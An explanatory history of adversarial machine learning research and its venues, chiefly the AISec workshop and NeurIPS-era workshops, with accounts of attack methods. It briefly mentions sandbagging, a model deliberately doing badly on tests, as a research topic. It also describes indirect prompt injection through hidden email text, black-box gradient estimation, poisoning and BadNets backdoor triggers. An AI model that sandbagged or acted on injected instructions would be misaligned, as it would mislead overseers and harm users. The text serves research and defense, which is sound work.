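# Where Security and Machine Learning Researchers Met on Adversarial Attacks: Workshops, Conferences and Peer Review

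## Two research communities and how each publishes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Two groups of researchers built the field. Computer security researchers study how intruders break into systems and how to stop them. They first encountered machine learning as a component of spam filters, virus scanners and intrusion detectors. Machine learning researchers design the learning methods, and many came to the field later, through image recognition.

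The two groups have not always read each other's work. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade and more, argued that research on neural networks was rediscovering phenomena that earlier work had explored at length. Both worked in the older tradition and had a stake in the claim, but the dates support them, since attacks on spam filters appeared in print in 2004, ten years before the wave of papers on image recognition. The two groups have also continued to use different terms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observed that security taxonomies usually use "confidentiality" where researchers who study attacks on learning systems say "privacy", even when the secret is the model itself.

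### The attacks

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above 2. "Lottery" has a weight of 3 and "winner" 2, while "meeting" and "agenda" have −2 each. A message with "lottery" and "winner" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda" at the bottom, the score drops to 1 and the filter lets the message through, although anyone who opens it still sees an advertisement. Small changes to a picture of a stop sign can likewise make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign.

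**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. Many spam filters keep learning from mail that users mark as junk. An attacker can send junk full of words like "meeting" and "agenda". When users mark it, the filter learns that these words indicate spam, and eventually it blocks real business mail. In *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used a working filter, SpamBayes, to show how a classification of attacks could guide an attacker.

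A **backdoor** is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until the attacker triggers it. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs to an image classifier's training data, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "speed limit". The trained classifier handles ordinary signs correctly, so a routine test finds nothing wrong, but it fails when the attacker puts a white square on a sign. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input.

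Chatbots brought two more kinds of attack. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on building a weapon. In a **jailbreak**, the user gets around the refusal, perhaps by asking for the same instructions as a scene in a novel. In **prompt injection**, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. For example, someone asks an assistant program to summarize the day's email, and one message contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. The language model receives the user's request and the stranger's line as one run of text and may act on both. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form because the hostile text arrives through a document. They also recognize a direct form, in which the user types it.

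### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Calling a filter "secure" means little without a **threat model**, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli set out a version that much of the field uses in some form.

An attacker may want to slip something past the system (a violation of integrity), make the system useless to its owners (availability), or extract information about its data or users (privacy). The spammer with the extra words wants the first, and the one who poisons the filter until it blocks real mail wants the second.

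Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features the system measures, f the learning algorithm and w the values it has learned, such as the word weights above. A "white-box" attacker knows all four. A "gray-box" attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a substitute and tests attacks on it. A "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. Biggio and Roli object that "black-box" exaggerates the attacker's ignorance, since anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it learned from animal pictures. Vassilev and colleagues do allow for attackers with no knowledge at all, and consider black-box attacks the most practical kind.

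An attacker's capability depends on which data they can alter and by how much. Biggio and Roli write Φ(x) for the permitted alterations of an input x. A disguised malicious program, for instance, must still do its damage. The attack then becomes an optimization problem of finding the input in Φ(x) that best serves the attacker's goal, given the attacker's knowledge θ. Assuming the attacker has full knowledge gives an estimate of the worst case, and can change which system looks better. Biggio and Roli sketch two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate without an attack falls behind as the attack grows stronger.

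In an **adaptive attack**, the attacker knows about the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. Spammers did this long before the term was common in papers. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images, where filters that analyze words could not find it. Defenders responded with software that extracted text from images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images to confuse that software.

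Researchers who test a defense can adapt their attacks to it, as spammers do. Suppose a defense blurs every image before classifying it. Adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier may well fail, because the blur wipes out the small changes. An adaptive attacker searches for changes that survive the blur. The same defense may look excellent in the first test and worthless in the second. The choice of test matters a lot because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes offer. The evidence for most defenses is experimental, so readers have to ask how hard the experimenters tried to break them.

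### Conferences, committees and workshops

Researchers in most sciences publish their main results in journals, but computer scientists publish theirs at conferences, largely because reviewers must finish before the conference date. Journals can take much longer than their editors plan. In January 2008, the researcher Pavel Laskov's *CfP* (2008) announced a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on adversarial environments, with final decisions due by late August. The issue appeared in 2010. By contrast, for the 2026 Symposium on Security and Privacy, IEEE, the engineering society that sponsors it, required the final text within a month of acceptance and promised to put each paper online immediately, free to read.

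A program committee is the group of researchers who choose a conference's papers. Several members review each submission before the committee decides. Very large conferences need layers of management. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes "area chairs" and "senior area chairs" settling borderline cases together. In double-blind review, the reviewers do not learn who wrote the paper and the authors do not learn who reviewed it. This is meant to stop a famous name from helping a weak paper, though reviewers can still identify authors who post their work online beforehand. USENIX, the association that runs one of the security conferences, uses single-blind review, in which only the reviewers are anonymous, to check the code and data behind papers it has already accepted.

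A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single subject, usually lasting a day and held beside a conference. Its own organizers choose the speakers and any papers. Some workshops restrict attendance. USENIX limited one workshop at its 2007 Security conference to invited attendees, with preference for people whose position papers or presentations had been accepted. The conference itself reviews the workshop proposal. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102, after at least two reviewers had looked at each, and it generally leaves each workshop to issue its own call for papers. Readers therefore cannot infer from the conference's name how carefully a workshop paper was reviewed.

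Workshops also differ in whether they are **archival**, meaning that they publish their papers in formal proceedings. Work published at an archival venue normally cannot appear again at another conference. AISec, the security workshop founded in 2008, is archival. Papernot (2018), a talk given there, appears in proceedings published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Many workshops at machine learning conferences are non-archival. They may post papers on a website, but authors can still submit the work elsewhere.

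In the 2008 journal call, Laskov asked for unpublished research and would take previously published work only after significant revision or extension. The same call urged people who had presented at a workshop the month before to send full-length papers based on that work. Someone whose workshop paper did not count as a publication could simply finish it and submit, while someone with a paper in formal proceedings would have had to add substantially to it first. A non-archival workshop therefore lets authors show unfinished work, or show finished work early, and still publish it later. An archival workshop gives them a permanent publication, but they can no longer submit the same result elsewhere as new work.

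### The seven conferences

Security researchers recognize four leading conferences. The oldest is the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), which has met since 1980. SoS-VO's *47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists its latest meeting as May 18–20, 2026, with workshops the following day. The USENIX Security Symposium reached its 35th edition the same year. The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) both date from 1993. Submissions to S&P more than doubled from 457 in 2017 to 952 in 2021, and acceptances rose from 60 to 115, according to the conference directory MyHuiban. All four conferences now publish hundreds of papers.

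The machine learning conferences are far bigger. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since, began in 1987 with 90 papers, by Paper Copilot's count. ELLIS's *NeurIPS 2026* counts 9,112 accepted contributions across all tracks, up from 6,233 a year earlier, for the fortieth edition in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which dates from 1980, reports 24,661 main-track submissions, 6,552 accepted papers and 44 workshops for 2026. AIhub cites the organizers' figure of more than 20,000 attendees in Seoul. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the youngest of the three, started in 2013 and also accepts thousands of papers.

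ICML accepted more than fifty times as many papers in 2026 as S&P did in 2021. S&P has grown since then, so the gap is now narrower, but security conferences are still small by comparison.

### Two early meetings

Researchers had been applying machine learning to security problems for some years before anyone arranged regular meetings about attacks on machine learning itself. In their introduction to a set of journal papers on machine learning for computer security, Chan and Lippmann (2006) mentioned two workshops, from 2003 and 2004. They were mainly interested in detecting attacks more efficiently and reliably.

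In December 2007 Richard Lippmann, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Pavel Laskov, of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST and the University of Tübingen, organized a NIPS workshop focused on adversaries. The workshop abstract, NIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, begins with the problem that attackers tamper with training data and change their methods to defeat each new system. The organizers wanted to find out whether different security applications had problems and solutions in common, and whether machine learning could work well under such conditions. They also hoped to start a dialog between the two fields and to interest more of the NIPS audience in security. One contribution was Ahmed Syed, Feamster and Gray's *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* (2008), which a University of Maryland catalog lists as a journal article, with the workshop named as the journal.

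The main product was a special issue of four papers, edited by Laskov and Lippmann. Barreno and colleagues contributed their classification of attacks, which Biggio and Roli still built on in 2017. The other three papers dealt with classifiers that tolerate missing or corrupted features, malicious code that rewrites itself to escape detection, and web pages built to manipulate search rankings.

The second meeting ran from September 9 to 14, 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center that hosts week-long gatherings of computer scientists. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* lists Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley, Fabio Roli of Cagliari, and again Laskov as organizers, with Blaine Nelson of Tübingen as coordinator. The 29 listed participants included Lippmann and Battista Biggio, along with people from Google, Microsoft and Germany's federal office for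 information security. Much of the discussion was about unease with using machine learning in security products at all. Participants wanted methods whose workings an operator could inspect and correct, and benchmarks for measuring how secure a learning algorithm is.

Two publications followed, both by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) and both titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*. The first is a report covering 22 invited talks and three working groups. The second is a manifesto in which they set out research priorities, above all formal methods with provable security guarantees, on which they found little existing work. They also listed areas outside security where similar problems might arise, including copyright enforcement, computer vision (chiefly for its use in biometrics) and sentiment analysis. Within about a year of the manifesto, image classifiers had become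 the best-known target in the field.

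## The AISec workshop, 2008 to 2026

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, first met on October 27, 2008, in Alexandria, Virginia, alongside the CCS conference. Security researchers started the workshop, and it has taken place every year since, while the NIPS workshop of 2007 and the Dagstuhl week of 2012 each took place only once.

In their welcome message for the second edition, the organizers gave their mission as more collaboration between security and AI researchers, which they thought was the best way to realize the "security and privacy benefits of today's ubiquitous information" (ACM's page for *AISec '09*, 2009). They mainly hoped that AI would help security, and the message does not mention attacks on AI. The title of the proceedings, "Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence", also put security first until the organizers reversed the order in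 2013 (dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*).

### The first programs

The first call for papers drew 20 submissions. The program committee accepted seven research papers and two position papers, which argue for a view or a research agenda instead of reporting a finished result. Most of the papers dblp lists under *1st AISecCCS 2008* treat machine learning as a tool. Yan Zhou and Meador Inge used data compression to detect malicious software. Marius Kloft, Pavel Laskov and colleagues worked on automatically choosing which features an anomaly detector should use. Others wrote about worms, flooding attacks on networks and reputation scores. Two papers dealt with ordinary users. One proposed a new kind of captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and the other described a way for people to guide software as it learned their privacy preferences.

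Only one of the nine papers, *Open Problems in the Security of Learning*, was about attacks on machine learning. It had eight authors, led by Marco Barreno and including Anthony Joseph, Blaine Nelson and Doug Tygar, who later helped to organize the Dagstuhl week. The position paper proposed three lines of research.

The first was to find limits on how much an attacker can influence a learning system. Suppose a program learns what normal network traffic looks like by averaging the past 100 days, each with about 50 gigabytes. An attacker who controls one day and sends 5,050 gigabytes doubles the average to 100, and can push it higher by sending more. If the program uses the median instead, the same attacker barely moves it and would need to control about half the days to set it to any value. A defender who has such a limit knows the worst case without guessing which trick the attacker will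 use.

The Berkeley group also wanted to measure how much each ability helps an attacker. One spammer may be able to read a filter's training mail but not change it, while another can add messages but cannot control whether users mark them as junk. If adding messages does far more damage, defenders should focus on preventing it. The group's last proposal was to develop learning methods for hostile settings from the start.

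In a position paper at the 2009 workshop, Laskov and Kloft proposed a way to work on the first problem. They would formally describe what the deployed system has learned and what the attacker may do, then compute the best possible attack. Biggio and Roli's optimization problem, described earlier, has the same form. The other nine papers that year covered subjects such as botnets, malware and privacy on social networks.

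### A classification of attacks

By 2011 the proportions had hardly changed. Benjamin Rubinstein, one of the eight Berkeley authors, wrote in the welcome to the *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* (Rubinstein, 2011) that the committee had accepted seven research papers and three position papers from 18 submissions. The program, listed in dblp's *4th AISec@CCS 2011*, includes papers on malicious web pages, fraudulent job postings and classifying malware by its visual texture. Only one of the ten accepted papers, a position paper by Nelson, Battista Biggio and Laskov, dealt with the risks of learning when an adversary is present. All three were at Dagstuhl eleven months later.

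The paper that people remember from 2011 did not go through the call at all. Tygar had given the keynote in 2010, and the organizers invited a written version, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Ling Huang, Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar. Its best-known part is a classification of attacks by three properties:

- **Influence.** In a *causative* attack, the attacker alters the training data. In an *exploratory* attack, the attacker leaves training alone and works on the finished system, by sending it inputs or studying its answers.
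- **Security violation.** The attack violates *integrity*, *availability* or *privacy*, the three categories that Biggio and Roli later used in their threat model.
- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack is aimed at particular inputs, an *indiscriminate* one at a whole class of them.

The combinations give twelve kinds of attack. One example is the dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter. It works like the spam filter poisoning described earlier, except that the junk mail contains a whole dictionary, so the filter learns to treat nearly every word as a sign of spam. The attack is causative because it works through the training data, it violates availability because the victims lose legitimate mail, and it is indiscriminate because it does not matter whose mail they lose. In 2008 experiments, the Berkeley researchers made the filter useless by controlling only 1 percent of its training messages.

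If the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, the junk mail needs only the words likely to appear in that bid. This makes the attack targeted and leaves the other two properties the same. The victim also has a harder time noticing it, since most mail still arrives.

Huang and colleagues then considered what limits an attacker in practice. They distinguished an attacker who can insert a limited number of training examples from one who can slightly alter many existing examples. They also discussed how much attackers are likely to know about the features and the algorithm, and what defenders can do in response. The paper was partly a summary of several years of work at Berkeley, and it did a lot to establish the field's name.

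### Submissions and topics

ACM's table of submissions on the *AISec '09* page covers nine of the first eleven editions. The figures for the other two, 2009 and 2011, come from the welcome messages.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2009 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2010 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2011 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| 2012 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2013 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
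| 2014 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 2015 | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| 2016 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 2017 | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| 2018 | 32 | 9 | 28% |

Submissions to AISec rose by half in 2016, but the committee kept accepting between nine and twelve papers, probably because a one-day workshop with a talk for each paper has room for few more. By 2023 the organizers had switched to four short talks and posters for all the papers, and the number of papers rose to 21. It was 18 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 39 in 2026.

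The topics also changed. The next table divides the accepted papers from six editions into those about the security or privacy of learning systems and the rest, most of which use AI for security. The counts up to 2023 are based on titles, plus abstracts for 2018, and exclude keynotes, invited papers and short contributions. The 2026 figures use the workshop's own categories.

| Year | Accepted papers | Security or privacy of AI | AI for security, and other |
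|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2011 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2017 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 2018 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2023 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| 2026 | 39 | 24 | 15 |

AISec accepts so few papers a year that two or three can noticeably change a year's figures, as the drop from 2017 to 2018 suggests. Some papers are also hard to classify. For example, a paper on backdoors in malware detectors concerns both an attack on AI and a security product. But the difference between the first two rows and the last two is too large to depend on how anyone classifies such papers.

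### Deep learning at the 2017 workshop

The tenth edition, in Dallas, opened with a session on deep learning. dblp's *10th AISec@CCS 2017* lists four papers in that session, including Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's study of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Two of the other papers made attacks practical in situations where they had not been.

An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier can compute its *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Attackers usually use the gradient to build adversarial examples. Black-box attackers do not have it, so earlier researchers had used a substitute model to build them.

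Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did without the substitute. Their method, zeroth order optimization, estimates the gradient from the classifier's answers. The attacker makes one pixel value a little higher, then a little lower, and compares the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here x is the picture, f is the score that the attacker wants to reduce, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a change to the i-th pixel value alone. If brightening the pixel lowers the score, the attacker brightens it, then moves to another.

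The difficulty is the number of queries the attack needs. A color picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size for classifiers at the time, has 268,203 values. Estimating the whole gradient once takes two queries per value, or over half a million, and an attack needs many such steps. Chen and colleagues reduced the work by changing only a few values at a time, starting with coarse changes and refining them later, and concentrating on the parts of the picture that matter most. In their tests, the attack was about as successful as the leading attack with full access to the model, and much more successful than attacks through a substitute model. It needs the classifier's numerical scores, so in this form it fails against a service that returns only a label.

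The other paper, by Luis Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, was about poisoning. Choosing the most harmful training example involves two nested problems. The attacker wants the example to cause as many errors as possible after training, but each adjustment to it changes the weights the learner would end up with. In symbols, the attacker chooses the poisoned data P to maximize L(V, w*), the error on test data V, where w* are the weights that minimize the training error on the clean data and P together.

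Earlier poisoning methods used equations that describe a fully trained learner. These are slow to solve for large models, and researchers had attacked only a limited class of systems that sort inputs into two categories. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran training for a limited number of steps and then retraced it backwards, working out at each step how the poisoned example had affected the weights. The "back-gradient" in their title refers to this retracing. The method works on any learner that trains by following gradients, including neural networks, and they tried it on spam filtering, malware detection and handwritten digit recognition. Poisoned examples made for one learning algorithm could also harm another, so an attacker might not need to know which algorithm the victim uses.

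Two more of the 2017 papers proposed defenses against poisoning. One, by Chang Liu, Bo Li and colleagues, was for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The other used records of where training data came from to find the data that had been tampered with. Six of that year's eleven full papers were about attacking or defending machine learning.

In *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)*, the organizers, Biggio, Freeman and colleagues (2017), still wrote of security and machine learning researchers that "neither community devotes much attention to the other". In their view, security researchers mostly used learning as a ready-made problem solver, and learning researchers seldom thought about security when they designed algorithms. They called AISec the primary venue for work that combined the two fields, but they had an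 obvious interest in saying so, and by then researchers were also publishing attacks at the main machine learning conferences.

Some of the following year's papers built on this work. According to the abstracts in ACM's *AISec '18* (2018), Yali Du and colleagues needed only 1,701 queries on average to make a well-known image classifier give any label they chose. The comparison with ZOO is not quite fair, because they started from a plain gray picture and did not need the result to look like anything, whereas ZOO alters a real picture too slightly for people to notice. For many attacks the picture's appearance does not matter, though, and theirs also worked against two commercial services, one for recognizing food and one for recognizing animals.

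In another 2018 paper, Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues reproduced seven systems for detecting hate speech and evaded all of them by adding typing errors, changing the spaces between words or inserting harmless words. Spammers had used the last trick since the early 2000s.

### Papernot's 2018 keynote

Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory, gave the keynote in 2018. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) started from a classic of computer security, the ten design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in the 1970s, and considered what each would mean for a system that learns.

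One principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it. A classifier could follow it by giving no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Papernot conceded that an attacker could adapt to the threshold, but this would take more effort. A filter that keeps learning could test every update on held-out data and discard any that changes its performance too much. An attacker would then have to poison it slowly.

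*Open design* means that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Papernot thought this applied strongly to machine learning, because an insider can leak a model, and an attacker can often train a good substitute from its outputs. The *work factor* principle compares the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. Papernot observed that early research on evasion had considered what an attack requires but most recent work had not, probably because researchers had turned to images, which anyone can alter instantly and for free, while an intruder has a harder time disguising network traffic.

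Much of the talk was about the lack of precise definitions. Privacy researchers had one in *differential privacy*. A learning algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a given person was in the data. With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The guarantee holds against any attack, including those not yet invented, whatever the attacker knows. Papernot pointed out that security had no comparable definition, and that researchers were describing attackers in terms that made sense only for images, such as the total change to the pixels.

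Papernot also hoped that security would turn out to be compatible with good learning. The evidence came from PATE, a method Papernot had helped develop, in which models learn from separate parts of a sensitive dataset and vote on each answer. Releasing only the answers on which the models strongly agreed improved both accuracy and privacy. Such answers are usually right, and one person's record, which only one model was trained on, is very unlikely to change them. Papernot conjectured that something similar was possible for adversarial examples.

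### Who ran the workshop

The list of proceedings editors gives a fair idea of who ran AISec, though it sometimes included officers of the host conference. Four of the five editors in 2017, including Biggio, signed the workshop's own summary. The fifth, Bhavani Thuraisingham, chaired CCS that year.

dblp gives Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon as editors for the first two years and Rachel Greenstadt for the third. All three were security and privacy researchers. People who studied attacks on learning soon joined them: Rubinstein in 2011 and again in 2014, and Nelson in 2013. Christos Dimitrakakis, whose main field was reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, was an editor from 2013 to 2015.

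Biggio gave the 2014 keynote, according to AISec's *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014), and was an editor from 2017 to 2019. Two colleagues from the University of Cagliari later became editors, Ambra Demontis in 2021 and 2022 and Maura Pintor in 2023 and 2024. Other editors included people whose papers were at least as familiar at machine learning conferences: Carlini in 2019 and 2021, Florian Tramèr in 2022 and 2023, Xinyun Chen from 2022 to 2024, and Matthew Jagielski in 2024.

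Some of this second group had trained with security researchers rather than crossing over from machine learning. Carlini took a doctorate with Wagner, a security professor at Berkeley, and Tramèr with the cryptographer Dan Boneh at Stanford. By the 2020s a generation of researchers was publishing in both fields, and AISec drew its organizers from it.

### Language models

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, AISec gave its best paper award to *Not What You've Signed Up For*, which introduced indirect prompt injection. Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and four colleagues wrote it. Many people cite it as "Greshake et al." because the preprint listed Greshake first, but dblp's *16th AISec@CCS 2023* page lists Abdelnabi first.

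Abdelnabi and colleagues studied the products companies were building on language models to search the web, read mail or complete a programmer's code. An attacker who hides instructions in what such a product reads needs no contact with the victim or the model. Until then, most people had thought of attacks on chatbots as something users did.

The researchers compared the effect to running an attacker's program on the victim's computer. Ordinary software separates the data it processes from the code it runs. In a language model this separation largely disappears, so retrieved text can determine what the assistant tells the user and which other services it calls. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. The possible consequences they listed included theft of personal data, false or slanted answers, and messages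 that spread like a computer worm by making an assistant forward them to other people.

The rest of the 2023 program (*16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, 2023) contained almost nothing on language models. It included six papers on privacy, several on malware and phishing, and two on attacks that use a device's physical behavior or timing to learn about the model running on it. Mario Fritz, one of Abdelnabi's co-authors, discussed the dangers of assistants built on language models in a keynote the same afternoon.

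AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) included only one paper on prompt injection among its 18, by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, and the best paper award went to a paper on a method for copying a model by querying it. In AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), five of the 24 titles contained the words "prompt injection" or "jailbreak". One of the five, whose authors included Carlini and Wagner, offered a defense that adds a few specially chosen tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. The 2025 best paper award went to Luca Pajola and colleagues for work on detecting phishing emails, a subject that would have fitted into the 2008 program.

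### The 2026 edition

The nineteenth workshop met in The Hague on November 15, 2026. The chairs gave the morning to AI for security and privacy and the afternoon to the security and privacy of AI. Each half had a keynote, four ten-minute talks and a poster session, with 15 posters in the morning and 24 in the afternoon (AISec, *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, 2026).

The division was not strict. Boris Köpf of Microsoft gave the morning keynote on a topic that would have suited the afternoon equally well, protecting AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves. He discussed *information-flow control*, an established security technique that labels data and tracks the labels. For example, an agent might label a stranger's email as untrusted, and a fixed rule could then prevent anything influenced by that email from starting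 a bank transfer, however persuasive the email is. Köpf contrasted this with defenses that only work most of the time and with asking a person to approve every important step.

In the afternoon, Alexandra Dmitrienko of the University of Duisburg-Essen discussed how attackers can disable a language model's safeguards by manipulating the components responsible for them. Dmitrienko also covered the risks of letting a model consult outside sources when it writes code.

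For the first time, the chairs and steering committee gave one award for each half. Pasquini and two co-authors won the morning award for using prompt injection as a defense. When a language model carries out an attack, the target system's owner can hide instructions where the model will read them. Kobe Sauwens and colleagues won the afternoon award for a study of data leaks in tools that guard language models or automate jailbreaks.

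The 2026 call for papers also added a group of ten topics called "AI Safety and Trustworthiness". The year before, the list had a single entry on the safety and ethics of generative AI. The new topics include specification gaming, in which a system follows the wording of its instructions but not their purpose; sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities; tests for dangerous capabilities; and the containment of autonomous agents. The list still includes spam and phishing, but some of the new problems can arise without an attacker, which is a considerable change for a workshop that began with worms and spam.

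Researchers could submit a new kind of paper proposing a benchmark, a standard test on which others can compare their systems. The chairs announced that they would reject any such paper without a working link to the benchmark. For the other categories, which were original research, position papers and systematizations of existing work, they encouraged but did not require authors to share code and data. Both runners-up for the awards were benchmarks, one testing whether AI agents stay within the agreed limits of a security test, and the other covering attacks that persist in an agent's memory.

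Every submission also needed a paragraph stating whether its authors had used generative AI and, if so, how much. The chairs allowed its use within ACM's policies. Reviewers had to make their own declaration, and the chairs warned them that giving any part of a submission to an AI tool could breach confidentiality.

The program committee had about 140 members, compared with 60 in 2023. To recognize the most helpful reviewers, the chairs created "distinctions", which appear as icons beside reviewers' names. The chairs explained the distinctions in an executive summary of the workshop. They calculated them from the reviewing data with a program that uses no language model, and published the code so that other organizers could run it.

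## Workshops on attacks and robustness at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2017

In December 2017, ten years after Lippmann and Laskov's workshop, NIPS hosted another workshop on attackers and learning systems. By then, neural networks had made adversarial examples a popular subject. In most years since, at least one of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR has held a workshop on attacks.

### The Stanford and NIPS meetings of 2017

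The US Army Research Office supported a one-day meeting on adversarial machine learning at Stanford on September 14, 2017. Most of the seven organizers were security researchers, such as Patrick McDaniel and Dan Boneh, but they also included Kamalika Chaudhuri, who works on machine learning. In the opening slides, *Welcome*, McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) asked which weaknesses are common to all learning systems and which come from particular techniques. In the afternoon, people split into small groups on subjects such as privacy, fairness and attacks on training. The organizers allowed no presentations in the groups and asked everyone to limit self-promotion.

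Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain gave the first talk. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) described ordinary machine learning as optimization and adversarial machine learning as game theory. A spam filter that learns from a fixed set of emails only has to find the weights with the lowest error. If spammers rewrite their messages whenever the filter changes, having the lowest error on past emails may be of little use. The designer then has to look for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior.

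The NIPS workshop, *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, followed on December 8 in Long Beach, California. Three of its six organizers, Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot and Dawn Song, had spoken at Stanford. The others were Bo Li, Chang Liu and Percy Liang. In their abstract, the organizers gave three reasons why machine learning lacked the well-defined attack models and proofs of traditional computer security. A learning system can be attacked in many ways, the source of its data is hard to trace, and nobody had suitable formal definitions of security for it.

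The day had four sessions. The first was about machine learning in security products, and its invited speaker was Alan Qi of the Chinese payments company Ant Financial. The second included a talk by Allan Dafoe on AI and international security. Goodfellow spoke about defenses in the third. The last session was on formal definitions and verification. Clark Barrett discussed proving properties of neural networks, and two machine learning researchers, Chaudhuri and Ludwig Schmidt, spoke about privacy and robust training. The main conference also had a contest between attacks and defenses that year.

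The workshop gave prizes for the best attack paper and the best defense paper. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong won the defense prize for a way to prove that no small change to a picture can alter a classifier's answer. The exact set of outputs that small changes could produce is too complicated to compute, so Kolter and Wong enclosed it in a larger, simpler shape. If every point in the larger shape gives the right label, no small change can fool the classifier. The test can fail for a classifier that is safe, because the shape also contains outputs that no small change can produce.

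### BadNets

The attack prize went to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University for *BadNets* (2017). Training a large neural network could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. The researchers asked what a dishonest trainer could do.

In their threat model, the user chooses the design of the network F and receives its weights, Θ′, from the trainer. The user then measures its accuracy, A, on private test data and accepts the network only if

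A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*

where a* is the accuracy the user requires. The attacker needs weights that pass this test but give wrong answers when a chosen trigger appears. A second network that watched for the trigger would do the job, but the user would notice the extra parts. The attacker therefore has to fit both tasks into the network the user asked for.

Poisoning does this, much as in the earlier example of the white square on a stop sign. The attacker copies randomly chosen training images, adds a trigger to the copies, labels them falsely, and puts them in the training set. The network learns the trigger like any other useful feature. In a first test on handwritten digits, the trigger was either a pattern of bright pixels or a single bright pixel in the corner, and in one version the attacker wanted the network to read every marked digit as the next one up. The backdoored network misread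 0.48 percent of clean digits, compared with 0.50 percent for a network trained without the poisoned images, and it gave the attacker's answer for more than 99 percent of marked digits.

Gu and colleagues next used 8,612 images of American traffic signs, in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
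|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall accuracy would not worry many users, although the bomb trigger lowered accuracy on speed limit signs by 12 percentage points. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but only if they knew roughly how well an untampered network does, and people who pay for training often don't.

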